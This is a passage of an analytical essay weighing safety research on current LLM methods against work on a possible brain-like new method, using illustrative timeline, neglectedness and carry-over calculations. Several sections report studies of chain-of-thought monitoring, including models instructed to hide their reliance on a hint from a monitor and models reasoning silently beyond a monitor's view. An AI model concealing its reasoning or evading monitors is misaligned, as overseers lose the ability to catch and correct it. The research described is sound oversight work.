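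But the median for past work is probably out of date too. In 2015 the researchers thought people had done three times as much work for the later case as for the early one. Since then, hundreds of people have started working on systems like today's. If the early case has now had three times as much work as the later one, the second model gives 0.78 ÷ 3 = 0.26, and an hour aimed at later AI is worth almost four times as much as an hour aimed at early AI. Ord (2026) thinks in *Broad timelines* that people who work professionally on making AI go well are already hedging strongly against its early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If so, some of the premium on early cases has gone, because people have already acted on it. One reader disagreed that the community hedges well, and complained that researchers working on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them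 in a short time.

### From dates to methods

Cotton-Barratt's calculation compares dates without considering which methods produce the AI. It would give the same answer if early AI came from a brain-like algorithm and late AI from an enormous LLM. He remarked, though, that expecting AI soon may push researchers to assume something about what kind of AI will arrive, so that they at least solve some cases. The urgency reply assumes that AI will come from current methods. Testing it requires the table's separate probabilities: 0.30 for current methods soon, 0.10 for current methods later, 0.05 for a new method soon and 0.35 for a new method later. These and all other inputs below are illustrative.

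Suppose first that Christiano was right and an hour counts ten times as much in either "soon" cell. (His fifteen years end in November 2031, a few weeks before the table's "soon" does.) Assume also that work on one method does nothing for the other. An hour on current methods is then worth

0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 3.1

and an hour on a new method is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.85.

An hour of work on current methods is worth about 3.6 times as much as an hour on a new method, although the two are equally likely to succeed overall. This is less than the factor of five assumed in the running example because some of the current-methods cases are late and some of the new-method cases are early. A critic who kept the same split between dates for each method would prefer to work on a new method if current methods had less than about a 21 percent chance of being the ones that succeed, compared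 with about 17 percent under a factor of five.

The exact size of the premium has a limited effect on the comparison. With these probabilities, any premium above one puts current methods ahead, but no premium can make an hour on them more than six times as valuable, because 0.30 is six times 0.05.

Recent guesses about the premium are close to Christiano's. The blog Multiplier gives work a weight of 3 if the important decisions about AI come before 2029, 1 if they come between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if they come after 2036, so the highest weight is nine times the lowest. With these weights, a period that contains 15 percent of the important decisions deserves 44 percent of a person's concern. But the weights aren't much better founded than the older guesses. Their author adapted them crudely from answers to a slightly different question in a funder's internal 2024 survey, and says they could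 be totally wrong.

### The cell where almost nobody works

Using a single premium for every early case is a problem. The premium exists because little work will get done before an early deadline, but the amount of work also depends on the method. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 from an LLM, it will follow years of work by hundreds of people on aligning LLMs, whereas hardly anyone will have prepared for it if it comes from something else.

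So each cell needs its own total. The table below uses invented units of work and divides each probability by the total to get the worth of one more unit. (These figures are on a different scale from 3.1 and 0.85, so only the comparison between the two methods means anything.)

| Case | Probability | Total work | Worth of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, soon | 0.30 | 10 | 0.030 |
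| Current methods, later | 0.10 | 100 | 0.001 |
| New method, soon | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| New method, later | 0.35 | 50 | 0.007 |

With the same probabilities as before, an hour on current methods is now worth 0.031 and an hour on a new method is worth 0.107, about 3.5 times as much. Nearly all of the new method's value comes from the least likely cell in the table, because almost nobody works on that case.

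Supporters of the urgency reply can't easily dismiss this result, because it follows from their own premise of diminishing returns. That premise favours whichever case receives little work, which might happen because its deadline is early or because it is unfashionable. Someone who uses this argument to defend work on LLMs has to accept it when Byrnes uses it to defend work on brain-like AGI.

The invented totals make the early current-methods case twenty times as well staffed as the early new-method case. Real headcounts are more lopsided. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging models towards good behaviour by optimising their output. It estimates that between one and five work on the safety of brain-like AGI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*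 (2025) counts 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and lists one person, Byrnes, under brain-like AGI. Another eight work on agent foundations, the general theory of goal-directed systems, which might also help with a new method.

Both counts are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter on the growth analysis pointed out that it misses many people in universities and other places that don't call their work AI safety. The counts also leave out the many researchers who would change subject if a new method began to look promising. How much they could contribute would depend on how long they had, which Byrnes puts at two years at most.

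Cotton-Barratt's second model would favour the new method even more, because one extra person is a much larger proportion of a tiny field. But that model assumes that work attracts more work, which apparently hasn't happened here. The growth analysis dates Byrnes's work from 2021 and still lists nobody alongside him in 2025, while the number of people in technical AI safety as a whole grew by about 21 percent a year.

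### How easily the result reverses

The calculation so far assumes that an hour of work on a new method is as relevant as an hour on current ones. That is generous to the new method, since nobody has seen it. If an hour on the new method is instead *n* times as relevant, it is worth 0.107 × *n*, which is less than an hour on current methods when *n* is below about 0.29.

*n* could easily be that low. By Christiano's worst-case calculation, a bet on one of four equally likely new methods keeps only a quarter of its value on average, so *n* is 0.25 and an hour of work on current methods is again worth more. Someone considering work on brain-like AGI should likewise ask how likely it is that a new method, if one comes, will be that particular design. Byrnes would put that probability well above 29 percent. Someone who thinks the next big idea could be almost anything would not, and should be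 more hesitant to join him.

Multiplier argues that research for later cases is worth less for two reasons: more people will eventually work on those cases, and the researcher has to speculate about a situation that might be quite different from the present one. The post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* is less pessimistic. It argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could help, because people could hand it to AIs once they can do research well enough, and would then rely less on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. That would make early work on a neglected method more relevant, but only if such AIs arrive before the method does.

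The value of an hour is one over the total only when the total is above *x*, the least amount of work that could possibly be enough. Without that limit, the value would grow indefinitely as the total approached zero, and the formula would always favor topics nobody had thought about. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that combines a mysterious part with a long, predictable one, where even lucky people can't finish until they have done the predictable part. Working out how to align an unfamiliar learning algorithm probably involves plenty of predictable work too. If nobody can succeed with less than one unit and the cell will receive only half a unit, an extra hour there achieves nothing unless enough other people follow. The new method's value then falls to the 0.007 from its later cell, and an hour on current methods is worth more than four times as much.

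A milder change also removes most of the new method's lead. Cotton-Barratt noted that his models' results depended quite a bit on the logarithm. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work instead, a hundredfold increase in the total would make the next hour worth a tenth as much, rather than a hundredth. An hour on current methods would then be worth 0.105 and an hour on a new method 0.120. The new method would keep its lead only if work on it were at least 87 percent as relevant as work on current methods, and hardly anyone would claim that it is.

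Any work on current methods that carries over to a new one counts toward the new method's total of 0.5 and shrinks its lead in value per hour. The lead would vanish once that total reached about 2.1. So even if the argument is right, it supports moving some people to the neglected case, but not most of the field.

The other correction favours the new method. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one should average the worth of an hour over the possible totals, which isn't the same as working out its worth from the average total. Suppose the 50 units in the "new method, later" cell are an average of 95, if LLMs stall and people develop a new method in public, and 5, if it arrives with little warning, and that the two are again equally likely. The cell's value then rises from 0.007 to

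0.175 ÷ 95 + 0.175 ÷ 5 = 0.037,

which by itself exceeds the 0.031 for current methods.

### With shorter timelines

Forecasters have become much more confident about early dates during 2026. Someone who largely agrees with them might put 0.60 on current methods soon, 0.05 on current methods later, and 0.10 on each of the new-method cells, leaving 0.15 for neither within thirty years. The chance of a new method arriving soon has doubled because AI might speed up the search for one. The probabilities of early arrival would be too high for Ord, who told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median date for transformative AI was 2038.

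With the tenfold premium, current methods win by 6.05 to 1.10. With a separate total for each cell, they lose by 0.0605 to 0.202.

Shorter timelines hardly change the comparison unless one gives every early case the same premium, in which case they strengthen the case for current methods. The chance of early success has doubled for both methods, so the new method still leads by about 3.3 to 1, down from 3.5 to 1, and still loses if its relative relevance is below about 0.30. If the forecasts had raised the chance only for current methods, leaving the new method at 0.05, the lead would have fallen to 1.7 to 1. People who update on a new forecast therefore need to ask whether it also makes an early surprise more likely.

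### Forethought's challenge

All these calculations assume that an early case deserves extra weight. The main recent challenge to that assumption is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill. They compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each future is and ask how much good a person could do in it, which they call leverage.

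They accept that early cases are more neglected, but add that a later date gives people time to train more researchers and earn a return on their money. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's funding and staff, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources two to six times.

Taylor and MacAskill also object that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, each of them multiplied the probabilities that a handful of people don't seize almost all power, that no other catastrophe ruins things, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society manages to reflect and compromise well. Taylor's estimates make the future 1.29 times as valuable if automation comes in 2035 as it would be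 in 2027, and MacAskill's make it 1.54 times as valuable, mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power in the early case. But both also value the future more than one and a half times as highly if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2045, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045.

These factors don't weaken the urgency reply much. Dividing the tenfold premium by 1.54 leaves 6.5, and with the original probabilities, work on current methods is still worth more, by about 2.05 to 0.68. Even that is generous to the later cases, because the table's "later" runs well past 2045. Growth in resources could matter more. If someone's resources were to grow sixfold by 2035, that growth and MacAskill's factor would together almost cancel the premium, making the two kinds of work about equally valuable.

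A funder can grow resources like that by investing a million dollars and spending it in 2035, but a researcher can't save up this year's working hours, except by learning or by training somebody else. This is partly why Forethought gives the two groups different advice. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once plausibly do the most good by focusing on the early cases. In those cases there would be too little time to train many newcomers, so experienced people would be scarce. Money would be less scarce, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in a year or two. Forethought advises funders to focus on cases closer to 2035, when there would be more organisations to fund and perhaps a period in which they could pay large numbers of AI researchers to work under human control.

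Taylor and MacAskill don't put much weight on their own numbers. They started out thinking that the future would probably go better with longer timelines, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the early case come out best. They mainly defend the principle of multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of what it protects.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect most of the danger to lie in unusually early cases, and should work on those. Someone who thinks it very likely might do better to assume a late date, because those could be the only cases where the work has a chance of succeeding. Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early dates somewhat stronger. He also suggests analysing how the safety community divides its effort between timelines, which would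 help replace the invented totals with real ones.

Forethought's note says little about methods, but it does suggest that current ones may be unusually safe. LLMs learn from human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on those values. It seems much harder to instil human goals in a system that learned from scratch to win at a strategy game such as StarCraft. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI with AlphaZero, which puts it closer to the game-playing system than to an LLM.

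If that is right, an hour spent on a new method addresses a larger danger. Suppose an hour removes the same small fraction of the risk for either method, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with current methods and 40 percent with a new one. The value of an hour on the new method then rises fourfold, from 0.85 to 3.4, which is more than the 3.1 for current methods even with early dates weighted tenfold. With the probabilities from 2026, a new method would have to be about 5.5 times as dangerous as current methods for an hour on each to be worth the same.

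Taylor and MacAskill nevertheless think the overall risk is probably lower with longer timelines, because society would have more knowledge, more people working on safety and probably a slower transition. Those advantages would help much more with a new method that people developed gradually and in public than with one that went from obscurity to superintelligence within two years.

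## Estimating how much of today's work would carry over to a new method

The comparison between methods has so far assumed that an hour spent on current methods does nothing for a new one. This assumption favors the critics, whose charge depends on the work being wasted. Carry-over is the share of work on current methods that would still help if a new method replaced them, and it doesn't have to be large to change the result. Nobody can measure it before a new method arrives. The best ways to estimate it are to study how earlier changes in AI affected earlier safety research and to examine closely what each kind of research depends on.

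### Horse manure and motor cars

The computer scientist Jon Gauthier argued in 2018 that very little of what he called mid-term safety research might carry over to a new method. This research includes specifying rewards for learning systems, preventing unwanted side effects and keeping future systems under human control. Researchers in this area often assumed that their solutions would also help with much more powerful AI later. Gauthier warned of a "paradigmatic gap", meaning that people might build the later AI so differently that the solutions no longer applied.

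Gauthier's example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than a hundred thousand horses. Their manure dried into dust that polluted the air, washed into ground-floor apartments when it rained, and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A planner could either cut the number of horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or find better ways to clean up after them. Gauthier says he would have voted for cleaning up. Electric streetcars and motor vehicles then replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem.

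Safety research could fail in the same way if the problem it addresses disappears. Gauthier thought this might happen to the problem of specifying rewards, which matters only if future AI still learns from rewards roughly as it does now. Research could also fail if the problem remains but the solution no longer works. Runaway horses injured pedestrians and so do cars, but measures that protect people from cars, such as airbags and stop lights, would have been useless against a runaway horse. Cars also brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that nobody could have prepared for in the age of the horse.

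Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might change, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, reinforcement learning, learning by small adjustments to a fixed set of parameters, assuming that new data will resemble old data, and giving a system separate, well-defined tasks. He even included probability as a framework for learning, which he labelled heresy. He expected most of the list to be obsolete within decades.

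Several readers of Gauthier's draft replied that safety research might carry over to a new method. He agreed about the most philosophical parts but was not convinced about the technical work. Two others suggested that safety research might itself lead to the new method, for example if efforts to make systems withstand deliberate attacks produced a new way of building them. Gauthier thought this possible but saw little reason to call such work safety research, since he considered it simply better machine learning.

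Eight years later, most of the list still describes the leading systems. Developers train an LLM by making small adjustments to its parameters and deploy it afterwards, and they use more reinforcement learning than before. The assumption of separate tasks has held up least well, since the same LLM can translate a letter and fix a program. Gauthier was talking about decades, so this doesn't refute him. But the field changed greatly in those years, from agents that learned a single game to general language models, and the problem of specifying rewards remained. Developers came to depend on a solution to it that researchers had first tried on simulated robots.

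### From simulated robots to chatbots

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train an agent without giving it a score to maximise. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to assign rewards that fit these choices. If the rewards it predicts over clips A and B add up to *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is taken to be

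exp(*a*) ÷ (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

For example, if *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the chance is 73 percent. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible. People compare clips of the agent's new behaviour, and their comparisons improve the predictor.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score in a set of simulated robotics tasks. Atari video games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agents did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The labour for about 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computation for an Atari run cost about $25.

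The experiments also showed how the method could fail. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of what people wanted. Some agents playing Pong, a simple table tennis video game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Other researchers soon used human preferences to train language models to summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to requests of almost any kind. They started with GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but often failed to do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, trained a reward predictor on the rankings, and used reinforcement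 learning to raise the predicted reward.

In 85 percent of comparisons, people preferred the largest resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, 21 percent of the new models' answers included made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 1.6 percent as much computation as training GPT-3.

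The central idea carried over, but many details didn't. The 2017 agents learned from scratch, whereas Ouyang and colleagues started with a model already trained on much of the internet. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and had to mix in some of the original training to stop the model getting worse at other language tasks. They collected most of their comparisons before reinforcement learning began, an approach similar to the one that had failed in Pong. Work spent perfecting the Atari settings in 2017 would have been of little use in 2022.

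Preference learning is now used alongside newer methods. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources of reward in reinforcement learning for language models: human feedback, computer checks of the answer, and an LLM that marks the answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that developers combine them because computer checks are reliable but need a checkable answer, while reward predictors work almost anywhere but need people's preferences and can be opaque.

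### What carried over less well

In the same year as the Atari experiments, Jan Leike and others at DeepMind published a set of safety tests in grid-worlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it aside or shove it into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In another, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is absent from some runs. Leike and his colleagues argued that an algorithm that misbehaved in such simple worlds was unlikely to be safe in the real one.

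Other researchers tried to prevent damage like the stuck box by penalising side effects, so that an agent would lose reward for changing its surroundings more than its task required. They calculated the penalty by comparing what the agent could still do after an action with what it could have done if it had stayed idle.

Neither line of work became a standard part of training language models. Ouyang and colleagues presented their project as a departure from research in "small synthetic domains", citing the grid-worlds as an example. None of the three forms of reinforcement learning in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* includes a penalty for side effects. Such a penalty is easy to calculate on a grid, where a program can list every possible state, but hard for an agent that edits a company's files and sends emails.

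The problems themselves have lasted much better. A coding agent that deletes someone's data to finish a job has caused a side effect, and evaluators still want to know whether an AI behaves differently when nobody is watching. This is Gauthier's second kind of failure, in which the problem remains but the solution doesn't fit. Some of the benefit may have carried over through people instead of techniques. Leike worked on the grid-worlds and the Atari experiments, and later co-led the team that applied preference learning to GPT-3.

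We can't estimate from these cases what share of today's work would carry over. They are a few examples picked in hindsight, and preference learning is among them because it succeeded. They also all stayed within deep learning. A technique that moved from a network that plays Atari to one that writes text might not work on a system that isn't a deep network.

Preference learning did survive a larger change in method, the arrival of deep learning. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from work published in 2012 and 2014, in which the reward was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen by hand. They had to replace both the learning algorithm and the form of the reward. Their formula for predicting people's choices from rewards comes from a 1952 statistical model and is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Preference learning could carry over because it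 requires only that people can compare the system's behaviour and that the system learns from rewards.

A technique can also carry over without solving the problem that matters most. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on existing models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Their models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The record is therefore better evidence about whether old work gets used than about whether it would make a superintelligence safe.

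### Trying a method on a different design

Developers can also test carry-over directly by applying a safety method to an unfamiliar design. One such method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Plans to do something harmful may appear there, and a second AI can flag them. But a looped language model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes each word, so it can do more reasoning between words and may need to write less of it down.

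*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether monitoring still works on such models. A model received a question together with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. Another AI, the monitor, then judged whether the model's written reasoning revealed that it had relied on the guess. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of questions right with the guess and 20 percent without it. At least three quarters of its correct answers with the guess then depend on it. If the monitor notices this reliance in 60 percent of those correct answers, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or 80 percent.

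In the harder tests, Wang and colleagues also told the model to hide its reliance on the guess. A small looped model scored 77.9 percent on logic questions with its normal four loops, but 41.8 percent with eight. Its score also fell from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science questions and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering questions. The other five kinds of task showed little or no consistent change. The team found no evidence that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

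That is mildly encouraging for carry-over, but the test was an easy one. The models were small, the researchers could reliably vary the number of loops in only one company's family of models, and a looped model is still a transformer that writes out its reasoning. A diffusion language model would be a harder test, since it typically drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing from left to right. A state-space model, which compresses what it has read into a running summary, would also be a harder test. A brain-like AI might not reason in text at all, which would leave this kind of monitor with nothing to read.

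### A method can weaken without a new paradigm

Chain-of-thought monitoring has also become less reliable on ordinary LLMs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on pre-release tests of leading models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

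One of the tests used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing down any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also work out something harmful without leaving a trace for a monitor to find. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, so they need to catch the ones that don't.

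Much of the cause appears to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without visible text as pretraining improves their text prediction, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

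*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds faulty rewards to the list of things that make reasoning harder to monitor, and repeats an earlier argument that we have readable reasoning through "good fortune rather than inevitability". LLMs reasoned in words because that helped them get the right answer, not because anyone designed them to be easy to supervise. As they need the words less, their reasoning becomes less useful to supervisors.

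So work on current methods can lose its value even if those methods produce transformative AI. This weakens the urgency reply, which treats such work as fully relevant in that case. But it only partly supports the critics, because the loss has little to do with new methods. It affects research that relies on a convenient tendency of today's models, and someone could make the same mistake with a brain-like AI by relying on how its first weak versions behave.

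### What brain-like AI would need

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to pursue whatever its rewards have taught it to want. He says people's innate drives, such as a liking for food, an aversion to pain and a desire for company, come from parts of the brain outside the cortex, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks a large part of aligning a brain-like AI would be designing its equivalent of these drives.

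Byrnes doesn't expect good motives to appear by themselves. If someone permanently set the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a wish to help anyone. He also points to high-functioning sociopaths as proof that intelligence doesn't require kindness. He therefore studies how the brain produces social instincts, and thinks working out the finer details of the cortex will do almost nothing for alignment, even though it may be the key to building the AI.

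If he is right, a lot of work on LLMs would carry over badly, because a brain-like AI that learned mainly from its own experience wouldn't start with an LLM's understanding of human values.

But the older research may be more relevant to it. The agents of 2017 learned from scratch and needed a reward that captured what people wanted, which is much closer to Byrnes's problem than fine-tuning GPT-3 was. The grid-worlds and side-effect penalties were also meant for such agents. Some of the work that fell out of use when LLMs arrived could therefore become useful again, and some of today's work could also fall out of use and later return.

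Even so, preference learning in its current form wouldn't solve the problem. Although people can compare two backflips, they can't reliably compare two plans they don't understand. A capable planner would also be good at finding actions the reward predictor scores too highly. And if a brain-like AI went from useless to superhuman within a single training run, as Byrnes thinks possible, there might be little time to collect comparisons at the levels in between.

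### What each kind of research depends on

The table sorts today's research by how much each technique requires of the AI, which seems to matter more than the technique's age or the system researchers first tried it on.

| What the work depends on | Examples | What a new method would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| The internals or habits of a particular kind of model | Mapping what parts of an LLM represent; reading its chain of thought | Similar internals, or the same habit of reasoning in words |
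| Training by feedback | Preference learning; rubrics; research on how models game their rewards | A system that learns from rewards or corrections |
| An overseer having to judge a more capable system | Debate; ways to check research that people couldn't do themselves | Only that people need to judge its work |

Work in the first row is the least likely to carry over to a new method. A map of one LLM's internals may not even apply to the next LLM. The general techniques for making such maps might last longer, because a brain-like AI would also contain a learned model of the world, and people would want to know what was in it.

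The basic idea of training by feedback survived the arrival of deep learning, and the method has since survived a large change in the kind of model. It should be of some use for any AI that learns from rewards, including the kind Byrnes expects. But little of today's work may carry over, because most of the effort goes into details such as data, training recipes and the faults of current chatbots.

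Research on oversight makes the weakest assumptions about how AI is built. Albanie told Filan that DeepMind would have to revise its plans for a Bayesian agent, which reasons by updating probabilities. He gave methods for supervising more capable AI as an example of work tied to present machine learning. Filan replied that such an agent could be uncertain about what people want, and that different kinds of oversight would give it more or less information about that. Researchers had developed some of the earlier theory with such agents in mind. Albanie largely agreed, as long as "Bayesian" meant only that the system handled uncertainty well.

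Even this work depends on more than the table suggests. Debate requires AIs that argue in words a person can follow and have been trained to argue honestly, and it takes time to set up. If a brain-like AI arrived suddenly, it might pose exactly the problem that oversight researchers study but leave them no time to apply their solution.

### Adding carry-over to the calculation

In the calculation that gave each case its own total of work, an hour was worth 0.031 on current methods and 0.107 on a new method.

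Let *c* be the carry-over. If a new method arrives soon, people will have done 10 units of work on current methods by then, and 10*c* of those units will count towards the new method's total. If it arrives later, they will have done 100 units, and 100*c* will count. The value of an hour on the new method is therefore

0.05 ÷ (0.5 + 10*c*) + 0.35 ÷ (50 + 100*c*).

An hour on current methods keeps its value of 0.031 and also earns *c* times the value of an hour on the new method.

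| Carry-over | Hour on current methods | Hour on a new method | Which is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.107 | New method, 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.056 | New method, 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.035 | About equal |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.025 | Current methods, 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.013 | Current methods, 3 to 1 |

Carry-over changes the result mainly by making the new method less neglected. It hardly raises the value of an hour spent on current methods. When hundreds of people work on LLMs and only a handful work on the alternative, a small fraction of the LLM work can exceed all the work on the alternative. At a carry-over of only 0.05, the early new-method case gets as much help from work on LLMs as from work aimed at it directly.

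The break-even point of about 0.12 changes little with the forecasts. It falls to about 0.10 with the shorter timelines that many forecasters adopted in 2026. It changes more if work on current methods loses value even for those methods, as has happened with chain-of-thought monitoring. If the next hour of work on current methods kept only half its value for those methods, the break-even point would rise to about 0.26.

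The critics can object that the formula treats all useful work as interchangeable. Suppose LLM research supplies good methods of oversight, but a brain-like AI also needs well-designed drives, which LLM research doesn't address. More work on oversight would not supply those drives. It might even make work on drives more valuable, because solving one half of the problem is worth more once the other half is solved. If Byrnes is right about what brain-like AI needs, the table understates the value of working on its alignment.

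Carry-over has a stranger effect if solving the new method's problem takes at least one unit of work. Without carry-over, the total in the early case falls short of that minimum, so an extra hour is better spent on current methods. Once carry-over reaches 0.05, the total reaches one unit and an extra hour on the new method begins to help. The new method is then the better choice until carry-over reaches about 0.12. Within that range, work on LLMs strengthens the case for somebody else to work on the new method.

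One could guess the real figure by giving each kind of research its own carry-over. Suppose it is 0.05 for work on internals and habits, 0.1 for training by feedback and 0.5 for oversight, and that these make up 30, 60 and 10 percent of the work on current methods. The average is then 0.125, almost exactly the break-even point. Changing the figure for feedback to 0.2 would raise the average to 0.185 and put current methods clearly ahead, while changing it to 0.05 would lower the average to 0.095 and put the new method ahead. The historical record isn't nearly good enough to tell these figures apart.

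A person choosing what to do next can partly avoid this uncertainty, because the average describes other people's work. With an average of 0.125, an hour on the new method is worth 0.034 and an hour on internals is worth 0.033. An hour on oversight, which has a carry-over of 0.5, is worth 0.048, provided that it helps with current methods as much as other work does. Even if the average were only 0.05, and typical work on LLMs were worth much less than work on the new method, an hour on oversight would still be worth slightly more than an hour on the new method (0.059 versus 0.056).

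## Deciding what can wait and how to divide the work

The figures so far compare an hour on current methods with an hour on a new method as if people had to spend both today. The urgency reply's last premise is that the hour on a new method can wait. If so, someone could agree with Byrnes that work on a new method is valuable and still leave it until 2032.

### The case for waiting

Delaney's version of the argument is about keeping options open. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, a researcher who has spent five years on language models can turn to something else and still have years to work on it. Someone who planned for a late date and then learns that transformative AI is two years away can't recover the lost time. A reader of Delaney's post put it more simply. If AI is far off, little is lost by doing the work later, and if it is close, the work has to happen now.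 So people should do the short-term work first and the long-term work afterwards, if they still can.

Waiting may also make the work better. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord wrote that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who starts early may study the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, do what others would have done anyway, or lack tools that arrive later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done closer to the danger.

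Without carry-over, an hour on a new method in the running example was worth 0.107 and an hour on current methods 0.031. Ord's discount to a tenth would reduce the 0.107 to about 0.011, making an hour on current methods worth nearly three times as much. But this would count other people's work twice, because the discount partly reflects work that others would do anyway, and the 0.107 already allows for that work.

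Ord thought some kinds of work were worth more when done early: finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, acquiring skills, and recruiting. An hour of recruiting at the start of a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He recommended concentrating on these for about a decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

That decade ended in 2024. Researchers can now experiment on very capable language models, so Ord's reasons for delay are much weaker for work on those models. A new method that nobody has seen is still about as hard to foresee as all advanced AI was in 2014. By his reasoning, funding should go first to people who can tell a promising learning algorithm from a dead end, and to those who can train others.

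One reader of Ord's analysis objected that a movement needs some real research to form around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like talking about it. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting early research that helps people choose a direction or makes a subject respectable enough for other scientists to join. Byrnes's work on social instincts could be worth funding for those reasons even if the eventual AI turned out quite different from the one he expects.

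### Work that more people can't hurry

Some research has steps that must be done in order. Ord compared it to a skyscraper, where each storey must be built before the next. He was less sure of this consideration than of the others, and the business examples he knew suggested that starting a couple of years ahead is enough.

Soares thinks alignment needs far longer. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 could be split into five-year pieces for 180 people working at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

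If AGI were 30 years away, the 180 people could wait 25 years before starting, but work on the other four pieces would have to begin within five. So nine tenths of the work could wait for decades, but a field that postponed all of it would fail because it hadn't put about four people on those pieces in time.

Soares invented these numbers to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. Many people can observe the behaviour of existing systems at once, so that work is mostly parallel, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He suggests that a field may need to train a generation of researchers on a half-right theory before anyone is both skilled enough to see what is wrong with it and young enough to replace it. Much of this theoretical work doesn't assume deep learning, so people who work only on current methods for now may be postponing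 the work they can't catch up on later.

How much harm a delay does depends on how long the chain of steps is. We can keep the original four-cell probabilities and assume that a new method is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period, "soon" (2027 to 2031) or "later" (2032 to 2056). A project for that method helps only if people finish it before the method arrives.

| Length of project | Chance it is ready in time if started now | If started five years later | Improvement needed to justify the delay |
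|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 10 years | 0.28 | 0.21 | 33% |
| 20 years | 0.14 | 0.07 | 100% |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0 | No improvement is enough |

The last column shows how much five years of extra knowledge would have to improve the project to justify waiting. Even a twenty-year project should wait if the delay would make the research ten times as valuable, and even a two-year project should start now if the delay would teach people almost nothing.

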